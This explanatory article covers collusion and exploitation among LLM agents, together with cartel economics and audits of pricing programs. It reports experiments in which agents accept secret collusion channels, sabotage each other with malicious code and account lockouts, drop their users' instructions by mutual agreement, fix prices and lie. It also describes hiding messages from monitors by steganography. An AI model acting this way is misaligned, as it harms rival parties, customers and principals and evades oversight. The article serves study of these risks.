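# Collusion among AI agents, and the exploitation of weaker agents and people

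## What collusion and exploitation mean

Collusion among AI agents is coordination through which some agents gain at the expense of rival agents, the people the agents work for, or the public. Exploitation is using an advantage in skill, information or resources to gain at another party's expense, and an agent can do it alone. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion between firms. Research later extended to simple pricing programs and, since about 2024, to agents that run on large language models.

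A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses messages and tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It calls a tool, such as a web search, a command line or a payment account, then reads the result and chooses the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

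Several agents may share one principal. In the research product of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, one agent plans a search and creates others that look for information in parallel. In a market, each agent may have its own principal, whose interests conflict with the other principals'. Software is also easy to copy, so an agent's partner or opponent may well be another instance of the same model, which has no close human parallel.

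### The parts of the definition

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that collusion has no universal definition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) takes its definition from the economics of cartels, where collusion means that several actors deviate together from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. A similar working definition for AI agents is coordination by some agents that benefits them or their shared aim, harms a third party, and breaks a rule they ought to follow or undermines a purpose they ought to serve. The agents that coordinate are called the coalition.

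In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), four agents play Liar's Bar, a card game in which a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and a player whose challenge fails moves closer to elimination. The experimenters offered one agent a private channel to a partner of its choice. Two agents with such a channel can tell each other their hands and leave each other's bluffs unchallenged. The pair is the coalition, the other two players are the harmed third party, and the broken rule is that hands are private and everyone plays alone.

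*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) supplied the formal definition that Zeng and Rudzicz use. Let π be the way all agents play when a coalition does not coordinate, π′ the way they play when it does, and U(i, π) the expected reward of agent i under π. The coalition colludes if U(i, π′) > U(i, π) for every agent inside it and U(i, π′) < U(i, π) for every agent outside it. An experimenter can check both inequalities from the agents' scores, without guessing what went on inside them. But the definition doesn't require the coalition to break any rule, so it also covers two shops that pool their delivery vans and win customers from a third, which most people would call competition. It also counts harm only to players, so it misses harm to a cheated principal or an overcharged public unless the modeller adds them to the game.

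A definition of collusion that refers to a rule is relative, because somebody has to supply the rule, but it isn't arbitrary if the rule exists before anybody dislikes the outcome. Competition law, an instruction to check a colleague's work and the conditions of an exam are all rules of this sort. The opposing view, expressed in the title of a forum post, is that *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, and it has some support. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation, and Idowu and colleagues list the "boundary problem", the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful teamwork, among the field's open challenges. The post also gives an example of the harm a broad rule can do. A model with a general principle against collusion might refuse all hacking work, since it would be colluding with its user against the owner of the target system.

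Some definitions of collusion don't require a harmed third party. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, another forum post, defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of interaction with other agents. This suits graders and checkers, which are useful only if they keep to their role. But the definition also covers an agent that fails in its role because another agent lied to it, and it would be odd to call that victim a colluder.

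A workable test for coordination is whether the other agents would have acted differently if one agent had, or if they had expected it to. Similar behaviour is not enough because, as Hammond and colleagues note, two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Agents that would each have done the same thing alone are not coordinating.

Intent is the most disputed part of the definition. It matters to competition lawyers, but *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. Idowu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to prove whether an LLM agent meant to coordinate or stumbled into a profitable pattern. LLM agents do leave more evidence than older pricing programs, because they write out explanations. Ten of the twelve models that Zeng and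 Rudzicz tested accepted both of the secret tools they were offered at least 98% of the time, although the tools were described as unfair. Many of their explanations acknowledged the unfairness, which would look like intent in a person. Yet the two models that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the same capability in about half of cases or more when it was described in neutral words. What a model writes about fairness may therefore depend more on the wording of the question than on any stable aim. This is a good reason to leave intent out of the definition and consider it only for questions of blame and liability.

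### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three ways groups of agents can fail. They distinguish the three by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but fail to achieve it because their actions conflict. In the survey's demonstration, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. The two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

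Agents whose objectives differ but overlap are in conflict when they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, by contrast, agents cooperate when they should not. Markets are the standard setting, but Hammond and colleagues also count it as collusion when agents with complementary interests work together toward something nobody asked for. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion in cooperative systems. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to fix much miscoordination. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because they stem from the agents' objectives.

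*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents came into open conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of one Claude model to port the same Python program, each to a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, the copies came to treat each other's edits as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although agents of that class often locked their rivals out before making peace.

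In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in, which is about the best available outcome when three instructions cannot all be followed. In several Mythos 5 trials, however, the agents ended the fight by deciding among themselves whose instructions to drop. They held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers handed the program to the winner and abandoned their users' instructions. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to be more willing to defer to a group may reduce conflict but also make large-scale collusion easier.

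### Tacit, explicit and secret collusion

Explicit collusion is based on an agreement that the agents state in messages. In tacit collusion, the agents exchange no agreement and sustain the collusion through their responses to each other's actions. (*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) uses "implicit" for much the same thing.) Most experiments on tacit collusion repeat one task, such as setting a price, many times, so agents can reward and punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds. An episode is one complete run of a task, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions within it.

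Anthropic's pricing game produced both kinds. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since identical sellers in fierce competition also end up at one price. A clearer sign is a supracompetitive price, one above the level that independent, competing sellers would reach.

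Agents can also communicate through a listings board by using it to signal. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues suspect that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may not hold for agents whose communication is very unlike ours. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an explicit agreement leaves a sentence that somebody could find.

In secret collusion, agents hide their communication from those who oversee them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covert coordination to steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight without leaving a trace in the transcript. One method is steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking text. A monitor is a person, model or classifier that looks for collusion in the agents' messages, written reasoning, actions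 or activations (the numbers inside a model as it computes). A monitor that reads only messages will miss steganography, which disguises the message, and tacit collusion, which involves no message.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) makes secrecy part of the definition of collusion. This seems too strict, because agents that fix prices in plain English, in a log nobody happens to read, harm their customers as much as agents that use a code.

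### Exploitation and the capability gap

An agent can exploit another agent or a person without a partner, but it needs some advantage over them. For AI agents, the advantage that attracts the most concern is a capability gap, which is a difference in relevant skill between two agents or between an agent and a person. Better information can also be an advantage. A seller who knows that a used car is faulty has an advantage over a buyer who doesn't, no matter how clever the buyer is. Each kind of advantage can also increase the other, and Hammond and colleagues note that disparities in model size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another.

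Anthropic measured one side of exploitation, how vulnerable weaker agents are to deception. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, and relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could catch the liar in a contradiction, but nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62 against the same liar. Because the lying scout was scripted and gained nothing from its lies, the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger agent would take advantage of a weaker one.

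Exploitation also need not break any rule, which makes it harder to forbid than collusion. An agent that negotiates better than its counterpart and takes most of the surplus may be acting legally and doing what its principal asked, yet the person on the other side still ends up worse off than if a better agent had represented them.

Collusion and exploitation readily occur together. A coalition can give its members an advantage that none of them had alone. The partners in Liar's Bar may be no better at cards than their opponents, but they know two hands instead of one. An agent can also collude with some parties while exploiting others. Anderson recounts how Claude models in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses, formed illegal cartels with some parties while lying and refusing to pay refunds. Coalitions can also be unfair to their own members, since a stronger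 member may keep most of the joint gain.

### Hard cases

**A thousand agents converge on an arbitrary option.** In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless opinions, assigned at random. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw the current opinions of all the others and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreement and no instruction to follow the majority (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, strong models at the time, reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none.

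One formula fits nearly all the models. Let m be the lead of the first option, the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. An agent then picks the first option with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, the "majority force", measures the pull of the majority. Suppose 55 of 100 agents favour the option, so that m = 0.1. With β = 2 the next agent picks it about 60% of the time, and the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.8 the figure is 54%, and the lead melts away. The tipping point is β = 1, and full agreement in a large group takes a β of roughly half the logarithm of its size. Because β falls as groups grow, each model has a critical size: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the study.

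Researchers disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributes the limit to perception, since agents recognise a strong majority at any group size but miss a narrow one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found no comparable weakness when the models did plain counting tasks, and attributed the effect to the social framing of the prompt.

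This is coordination by the test of dependence, since each choice depends on the others. It is not collusion, because nobody gains or loses and no rule forbids agreement. But if the meaningless options were replaced with "report the fault" and "stay silent", the same conformity could lead a group to a harmful choice. De Marzo told Öz that individually aligned agents can settle into collectively misaligned states through conformity alone. A small group might even steer the result. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments in which AI agents develop a shared vocabulary and a minority influences which word the group adopts.

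**Two copies of a model make the same mistake.** In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They had not conferred, but they were the same model responding to the same situation. Two copies that overlook the same error in a contract may likewise do great harm, but they are not colluding, because they have not coordinated. Copies can collude if they count on their likeness. Hammond and colleagues describe an old argument from decision theory that an agent facing its double should cooperate, because the double will probably make the same choice. If the agents of two sellers kept prices high on this reasoning, they would be colluding tacitly, even without messages or a shared history.

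**Agents share answers on a test that each was meant to take alone.** They gain a better score by breaking the rule of independence, at the expense of whoever relies on the result. Anderson therefore uses the term collusion for the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. According to the forum post on unwelcome cooperation, investigators found that those agents rarely tried to avoid human notice. The working definition covers this case, which would be hard to classify as collusion if secrecy were required.

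**Agents jointly waive a rule they cannot satisfy.** Suppose a worker and a checker need a signature from an office that no longer exists, and they agree to go ahead without it. They have coordinated and broken a rule, but whether anyone suffers depends on what they write down. If they report the missing signature, their principal can fix the rule. If they record the signature as present, the principal acts on a false record, and they are colluding against the person they were supposed to help.

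**A human directs many agents to commit a fraud.** *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* counts centralised control as a form of explicit coordination, and in one of its simulations agents pose as buyers and sellers to manipulate a shopping platform. The agents harm other customers and break the platform's rules, so they collude under the working definition, even though they are doing what their principal wants. In the espionage campaign by the hacking group GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the sub-agents received only harmless-looking fragments of the work, so probably none of them could have recognised a conspiracy. Cases like these show how much damage malicious people can do with coordinated agents, but they are poor evidence on whether agents would collude without being told to.

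## What a group needs in order to collude

A coalition whose members all work for one person can follow that person's orders. Rivals have no common boss, and each could usually earn more by breaking a collusive arrangement than by keeping it. Economists therefore ask when such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that every member gains by keeping to it even though nobody can take a cheater to court.

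Suppose two sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and each chooses a price once. If both charge the monopoly price, they share the market and earn 10 each. If one charges slightly less, it wins every customer and earns almost 20, while the other earns nothing. If both cut their prices, they compete the price down to cost and neither earns anything. Cutting never leaves a seller worse off, and it earns the seller almost 10 more if the rival keeps its price high. So both cut and earn nothing, although they could have earned 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, although in the textbook version a seller that kept its price high alone would do strictly worse than if it had cut too. Promising beforehand to keep prices high doesn't help, because a seller who trusts the other's promise has the most to gain by breaking its own.

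### Repeating the game

If the sellers meet repeatedly, each can make its future price depend on what the other did. In the simplest strategy, which Friedman analysed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), each seller keeps its price high but threatens to compete forever once anybody cuts theirs. Whether the threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. At an interest rate R it equals 1/(1 + R), and it is lower if the sellers may never meet again.

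Let C be a seller's profit per period while everyone colludes, D its profit in the one period in which it cheats, and P its profit per period during the punishment. Colluding forever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth D now and P in every later period, or D + δP/(1 − δ). Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

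δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

If each seller earns 10 per period by colluding, 20 in the period it cheats and 0 under the competition that follows, the threshold for δ is (20 − 10)/(20 − 0), or one half. At δ = 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and cheating 20, so the high price survives. At δ = 0.4, colluding is worth only about 17, so the high price collapses. A milder punishment makes collusion harder to sustain. If each seller still earned 5 under competition, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

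*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows how market features change the threshold. With n equal sellers, each gets only 1/n of the collusive profit but can still capture all of it by cheating, so the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n. If δ is 0.6, two sellers can hold the monopoly price but three cannot. The report's other results also start from the case of two sellers.

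| Change to the market | δ must be at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| There are n equal sellers | 1 − 1/n | 0.67 for three sellers |
| The smaller seller has market share s | 1 − s | 0.70 for a share of 30% |
| Prices stay fixed for T periods | (1/2)^(1/T) | 0.94 for 12 periods |
| In each later period an outsider may enter and sell at cost, with probability m | 1/(2 − m) | 0.67 for an even chance |
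| Demand swings at random by a fraction e above or below average | (1 + e)/(2 + e) | 0.60 for swings of 50% |
| Demand grows by a fraction g each period | 1/(2(1 + g)) | 0.45 for growth of 10% |

The condition is easy to meet. For n sellers it holds at any interest rate up to 1/(n − 1) per period, which is 100% for two sellers and 50% for three. If sellers can change their prices daily and the interest rate is 5% a year, about 7,300 sellers could collude. Yet Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, took it as a fact that collusion is impossible among large numbers of firms. So impatience is probably not what usually stops them. The difficulty must come from problems the simple model assumes away, above all agreeing on a price and seeing whether the others charge it.

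The model also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. In a known last round, both sellers cheat because no future punishment is possible. Since they will cheat in that round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, avoided this by telling their agents to maximise long-run profit and hiding from them that the game would stop after 50 rounds.

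However, the backward argument is fragile. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) notes that people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that if a player suspects, even with a small probability, that the other would carry out a threat against its own interest, the other has a reason to protect that reputation. An LLM agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict might create the same suspicion.

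### What the folk theorem leaves open

Under the folk theorem, if a game repeats without end and the players are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff to which the others could hold it. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the general result before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stricter version in which the threats that deter players from deviating must also be credible.

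Credibility matters because punishing is often costly. A seller who has to sell below cost to ruin a cheat would rather let somebody else do it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, both switch to the most damaging strategies for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. If either player shirks the punishment, it starts again. With more players, those who carried out the punishment are rewarded afterwards, which requires a game with enough scope to treat players differently. Friedman's threat needs no extra punishments or rewards, because competing is already each seller's best response once the others compete.

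The theorem shows that collusion can be stable, but competing forever is also an equilibrium, and so are countless arrangements at prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on whether an industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one.

Earlier work suggested that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game takes an impractical amount of computing, which is one reason to doubt that agents could collude. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that it can be fast if the players are programs with limited computing power and a memory, and if public-key encryption is possible. This removes the objection in principle, but an algorithm that finds some equilibrium need not find a profitable one, and two agents that each compute a different equilibrium have still failed to coordinate.

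It is also unclear whether LLM agents are patient enough. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how these agents discount later rewards, and that their effective patience may depend on the prompt and the reward as much as on the model. The theorem can't settle any of this, so the evidence has to come from experiments such as theirs, in which pairs of identical models divided two product markets between them without exchanging messages.

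### Detecting a partner who cheats

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the other members of the group can detect it. Stigler argued that policing an agreement is fundamentally a problem of information. A seller can keep its official price high while secretly giving one large customer a discount. Its rivals see only that they have lost a sale, which also happens by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds instead of the expected 15 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000 instead of the expected 300 can be almost certain that the die is unfair.

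Stigler calculated how likely a rival is to find out that a seller is giving discounts. If the rival hears of any one price cut with probability p, it hears of at least one among n customers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even when p is 1%, this is 63% for 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. A seller can therefore hide a discount to one big buyer but not a general price cut, so Stigler predicted that cartels would hold against small buyers but fail against large ones. He also expected cartels to do well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member then sees exactly what the others offered.

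Sellers who can't see a rival's secret discounts can still count the customers they lose. In one of Stigler's examples, there are ten sellers and 100 buyers, and a buyer returns to the same seller nine times in ten. A seller that secretly cuts its price can raise its sales by 5.4% at the expense of each rival, or about 50% in total, without arousing suspicion. If the nine rivals pool their records, the total gain it can make undetected falls to about 29%. Sellers can also remove the temptation to cheat by fixing market shares or assigning each customer to one seller, but Stigler noted that both methods leave evidence that the authorities can easily find.

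Ivaldi and colleagues use a simple model to show that colluding sellers lose profit when they can't see each other's prices. In any period demand may vanish, and a seller who sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or the rival undercut it. To deter cheating, the sellers have to start a price war after every such period, even if nobody cheated. Suppose each seller earns 10 in a good period, demand vanishes one time in five, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. By their formulas, a price war must then last at least two periods to deter cheating. These wars cost each seller about a quarter of what it would earn if both could see each other's prices. If demand vanishes more than half the time, collusion fails however patient the sellers are.

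### The chance of a fine

Harrington (2014), in *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion*, adds an authority to the repeated game. In each period of collusion there is a probability a that it convicts the sellers, who then pay a fine F each and never collude again. A seller who cheats still risks the fine in that period but not later, because the cartel has ended. With profits of 10, 20 and 0, colluding is worth (10 − aF)/(1 − (1 − a)δ) and cheating is worth 20 − aF, so the condition becomes

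δ ≥ 10 / [(1 − a)(20 − aF)].

If a is 15%, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.59 even without a fine, because a cartel that may be broken up has less future profit to protect. A fine of 40 raises the threshold to 0.84, and a fine of 60 raises it to 1.07, which no seller can reach. The expected cost of a fine of 60 is 9 per period, less than the 10 that collusion brings in, so the sellers would still profit if they could trust each other. An authority can therefore prevent collusion by making it unstable, which takes a lower fine than making it unprofitable.

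The 15% is realistic for human cartels. Harrington cites estimates of 13 to 17% a year for American cases between 1961 and 1988 and about 13% for European ones between 1969 and 2007. Those figures come only from convicted cartels, so we can infer little from them about undetected ones.

Real fines usually grow with the length of the offence, and Harrington shows that this can keep cartels from forming. The longer a cartel lasts, the larger the liability its members will probably escape if it breaks up, so cheating becomes more tempting every year. Firms that foresee the collapse have no reason to start. Harrington calculates that a penalty of 0.125 to 2.5 times the extra profit for each period is enough to deter them, depending on the chance of conviction and how much of the offence investigators can document. A fine that ignores duration might have to be 5 to 20 times one period's extra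 profit. The argument assumes that managers look many years ahead, since short-sighted ones would form the cartel anyway and see it fail later.

Fines can also make collusion easier to sustain. *The Impact of Antitrust Policy on Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Herre and Wambach, 2007), a preliminary paper, finds this effect in a model where sellers can't observe each other directly and demand shocks are rare. The effect is stronger when information leaks from the antitrust authority to the sellers.

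### Deals inside the coalition

In a Nash equilibrium, no member can gain by cheating alone. But members who can talk to each other can also cheat in groups. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) therefore proposed a stricter test for agreements among players who can discuss their plans freely but can't make binding commitments.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, give an example with three players who each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If players 1 and 2 show heads and player 3 shows tails, no player can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to tails, each wins a penny instead of losing one, and neither can gain by breaking the agreement.

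Moreno and Wooders call an agreement coalition-proof if no group of players, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing change of plan that benefits all its members. Any change that a single player can make alone is self-enforcing. A change by a larger group is self-enforcing only if no smaller group within it could gain by a further self-enforcing change. The prisoner's dilemma shows why ruling out every profitable joint change would be too strict. Two sellers who both charge low prices could gain by raising them together, but each would then undercut the other, so the joint change doesn't threaten the original outcome. Some games have no coalition-proof agreement.

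In the pricing game, a pair of cheats is less dangerous than a lone one. If three sellers earn 10 each and two of them undercut the third, they get 15 each for one period. The threshold for deterring them is one third, compared with two thirds for a single cheat, who would take all 30. Joint cheating is more dangerous when a majority can permanently exclude the rest. If three agents divide 30 by vote, any two can take 15 each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded agent can then offer one of them 16. The definition doesn't cover this offer, because it considers only further deals within the breakaway group.

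Communication can also make punishment less credible. After members catch a cheater, everyone, including the cheater, would earn more by agreeing to collude again than by fighting a price war. If members expect this to happen, the threat of a price war won't deter cheating. A private channel therefore helps a coalition reach an agreement but may make the agreement harder to enforce.

### The tasks of a coalition, for people and for software

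To collude, a group has to find partners, agree on terms and divide the gains. To last, it must also detect defection, punish it and avoid being caught. AI agents have clear advantages in some of these tasks and handicaps in others, and much depends on how people have set them up.

**Finding partners.** A manager who proposes a cartel to an honest competitor risks being reported to the authorities. LLM agents may run a smaller risk, since most of the models in Zeng and Rudzicz's card game accepted a secret channel almost every time. But the experimenters had supplied the channel, and an agent in a real market may not know who runs its counterpart or whether they will meet again. Idowu and colleagues list repeated contact within a small group and high barriers to entry among the conditions that favour collusion. Agents are easy to copy, which lowers the barriers to entry, because a newcomer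 can quickly put its own agent into a market and undercut the coalition. On balance, finding partners looks easier for agents than for people only where a platform keeps the same few agents together under stable names.

**Agreeing on terms.** Stigler observed that collusion is less feasible when its basis is unclear, and a full price list for many kinds of customer is complicated. Agents that can exchange messages should find it much easier than people do to agree on such a list, since they can go through thousands of prices in minutes. This advantage shrinks if they can't exchange messages. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models sellers who all understand that they should match a price rise but not who should raise prices first or by how much. The price settles below the best one they could have sustained. Ivaldi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether a Christmas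 promotion breaks a tacit understanding. Copies of one model may resolve such doubts in the same way because they reason alike.

**Dividing the gains.** A cartel's smallest member is the most likely to cheat, because it has the most to gain by cheating and the least to lose if the cartel breaks down. A seller with market share s needs a δ of at least 1 − s, which is 0.9 for a seller with a tenth of the market. People can repair an unfair split with side payments. Most agents own nothing, and a transfer from their principals' accounts leaves a record, so they would have to trade favours or divide customers instead. The problem disappears if the agents share an aim, such as getting a piece of work approved, and don't care which of them gets the credit. Dividing the gains is therefore harder for agents that represent rival firms than for agents that work side by side.

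A colluding group needs to notice when a member undercuts the agreed price. Software has an advantage where prices are public, because a program can check every rival's price continuously. It probably loses that advantage where prices are private, because agents can offer each customer a separate price in a private conversation. This is the secret discount Stigler described, on a larger scale than any sales force could manage. Customers' claims about a rival's offer are weak evidence because, as Stigler noted, buyers often invent offers to test a seller.

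A group must also be able to punish a member that cheats, and speed helps most here. If the monthly discount factor δ is 0.9, two sellers who can change their prices only once a year can't collude, because they would need a monthly δ of at least 0.94. If they can change prices every month, they need only 0.5. Agents can retaliate within seconds. Their developers could also write a punishment into the code, which would make the threat credible even when carrying it out would hurt the agent that punishes. An LLM agent is less dependable. If it keeps no memory between episodes, it can't punish earlier cheating or be deterred by the threat of later punishment. If its principal replaces it after a bad month, the punishment falls on a successor that never cheated.

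**Escaping notice.** Agents leave far more evidence than people, who can agree on a price in an unrecorded conversation. An investigator can read an agent's messages and written reasoning, and can rerun a copy of it in the same situation to see whether it repeats the behaviour. Collusion can still go unnoticed because there are so many records to check, some messages may be hidden, and the coalition could win over its own supervisor with a bribe. Even a coalition that is caught may be hard to penalise. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can change a sanctioned model by 1% and release it again under a new name, and there is no accepted standard for when it has become a different agent.

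## Measuring collusion by its effects

Messages are weak evidence of collusion, because agents can collude without writing anything suspicious and can discuss a collusive plan without carrying it out. American courts depend on messages anyway. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that a court can't see why a seller chose its price, and that independent sellers may also reach similar high prices because each accounts for what its rivals will do. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Recent decisions therefore require an express agreement, and tacit collusion alone is legal.

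The alternative is to measure what the agents gained and what others lost. This requires two things that are easy to get wrong: a benchmark, which is the result the agents would reach without colluding, and a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened if a particular agent had chosen differently.

### Profit gain

Profit gain places the sellers' observed profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

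profit gain = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive).

If the sellers in a market would earn 20 by competing and 60 by acting as a monopoly, and they actually earn 50, their profit gain is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75. The profit gain can fall below 0 in a price war.

The profit gain depends heavily on the competitive benchmark. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulate a market in which two sellers offer different products that cost them 0.1 and 0.2 per unit to supply. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competing sellers charge 0.50 and 0.55, far above cost, because many buyers prefer one product and will pay extra for it. Together they earn about 0.273 per buyer. The prices that maximise their joint profit, in steps of 0.05, are 0.60 and 0.65, which earn 0.291. An analyst who assumed that competition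 drives profit to zero, as it does when products are identical, would calculate a profit gain of 0.273/0.291, or 0.94, for two sellers who aren't colluding. Even a small error matters, because monopoly profit is so close to competitive profit. If the analyst put competitive profit at 0.268 instead of 0.273, the same sellers would have a profit gain of (0.273 − 0.268)/(0.291 − 0.268), or 0.22.

Even with a correct benchmark, profit gain doesn't show why profits are high. In the same market, Hartline, Wang and Zhang ran pairs of identical copies of a simple learning program. Each copy kept a running estimate of what every price was worth and charged the price with the highest estimate, except that 1% of the time it tried a random one. After a million rounds, most pairs had settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, which is a profit gain of 1. The program kept no record of its rival's prices, so it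 couldn't have detected or punished undercutting. The high prices came from inaccurate estimates, and a better program would have undercut its rival. Customers still overpaid as much as they would have under a cartel.

Economists disagree about how many simulated cartels are mistakes of this kind. Hartline and colleagues cite a well-known simulation by Calvano and co-authors, in which learning programs sustained high prices, and a re-examination by den Boer and co-authors, who found too little evidence that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies.

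### Auditing a seller's regret

Regret is the reward an agent lost by not making the best choice available to it. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing pricing programs by their regret, on the principle that a seller isn't colluding if it responds almost optimally to the market, including to its rivals' prices. Any seller can pass this test, whatever the others do.

Colluding sellers have regret. In the earlier example, each earns 10 but could earn almost 20 by cutting its price, so its regret is almost 10 in every period. A seller may be sensible not to cut its price if it fears a price war, but the audit takes the rivals' prices as fixed, so it counts the lost profit anyway. Hartline and colleagues designed it this way because they regard prices that depend on threats of punishment as collusive.

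There are two common ways to calculate regret, and the choice between them matters. External regret compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Calibrated regret also considers rules such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60 instead". Let c be the seller's cost, pₜ its price in round t, and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold at price p. Its profit at that price is uₜ(p) = (p − c)xₜ(p). Over T rounds, its calibrated regret is

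R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where σ is any rule that replaces each price with another.

Hartline, Long and Zhang show how a colluding seller can have no external regret. Suppose the second seller in their market always charges 0.66, and the first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. The first seller charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, and earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would earn it 0.177, so its external regret is slightly negative. But if it had kept the 0.30 price and charged everyone else 0.60, it would have earned 0.191. Calibrated regret counts this missed profit, so it detects that the seller was declining to compete for the better customers. The 2025 paper shows that external regret can also miss collusion when neither seller has private information, because one seller can lead a common type of learning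 program into charging high prices.

To calculate regret, an auditor has to know how much a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the original audit, the seller's program must try every price now and then and record how likely it was to choose each one. If it had a 5% chance of choosing a price, each sale at that price counts twenty times. The refined audit also accepts programs that never try some prices, but it assumes that sales at those prices would have been as high as the data allow, so a seller can't hide its regret by refusing to experiment.

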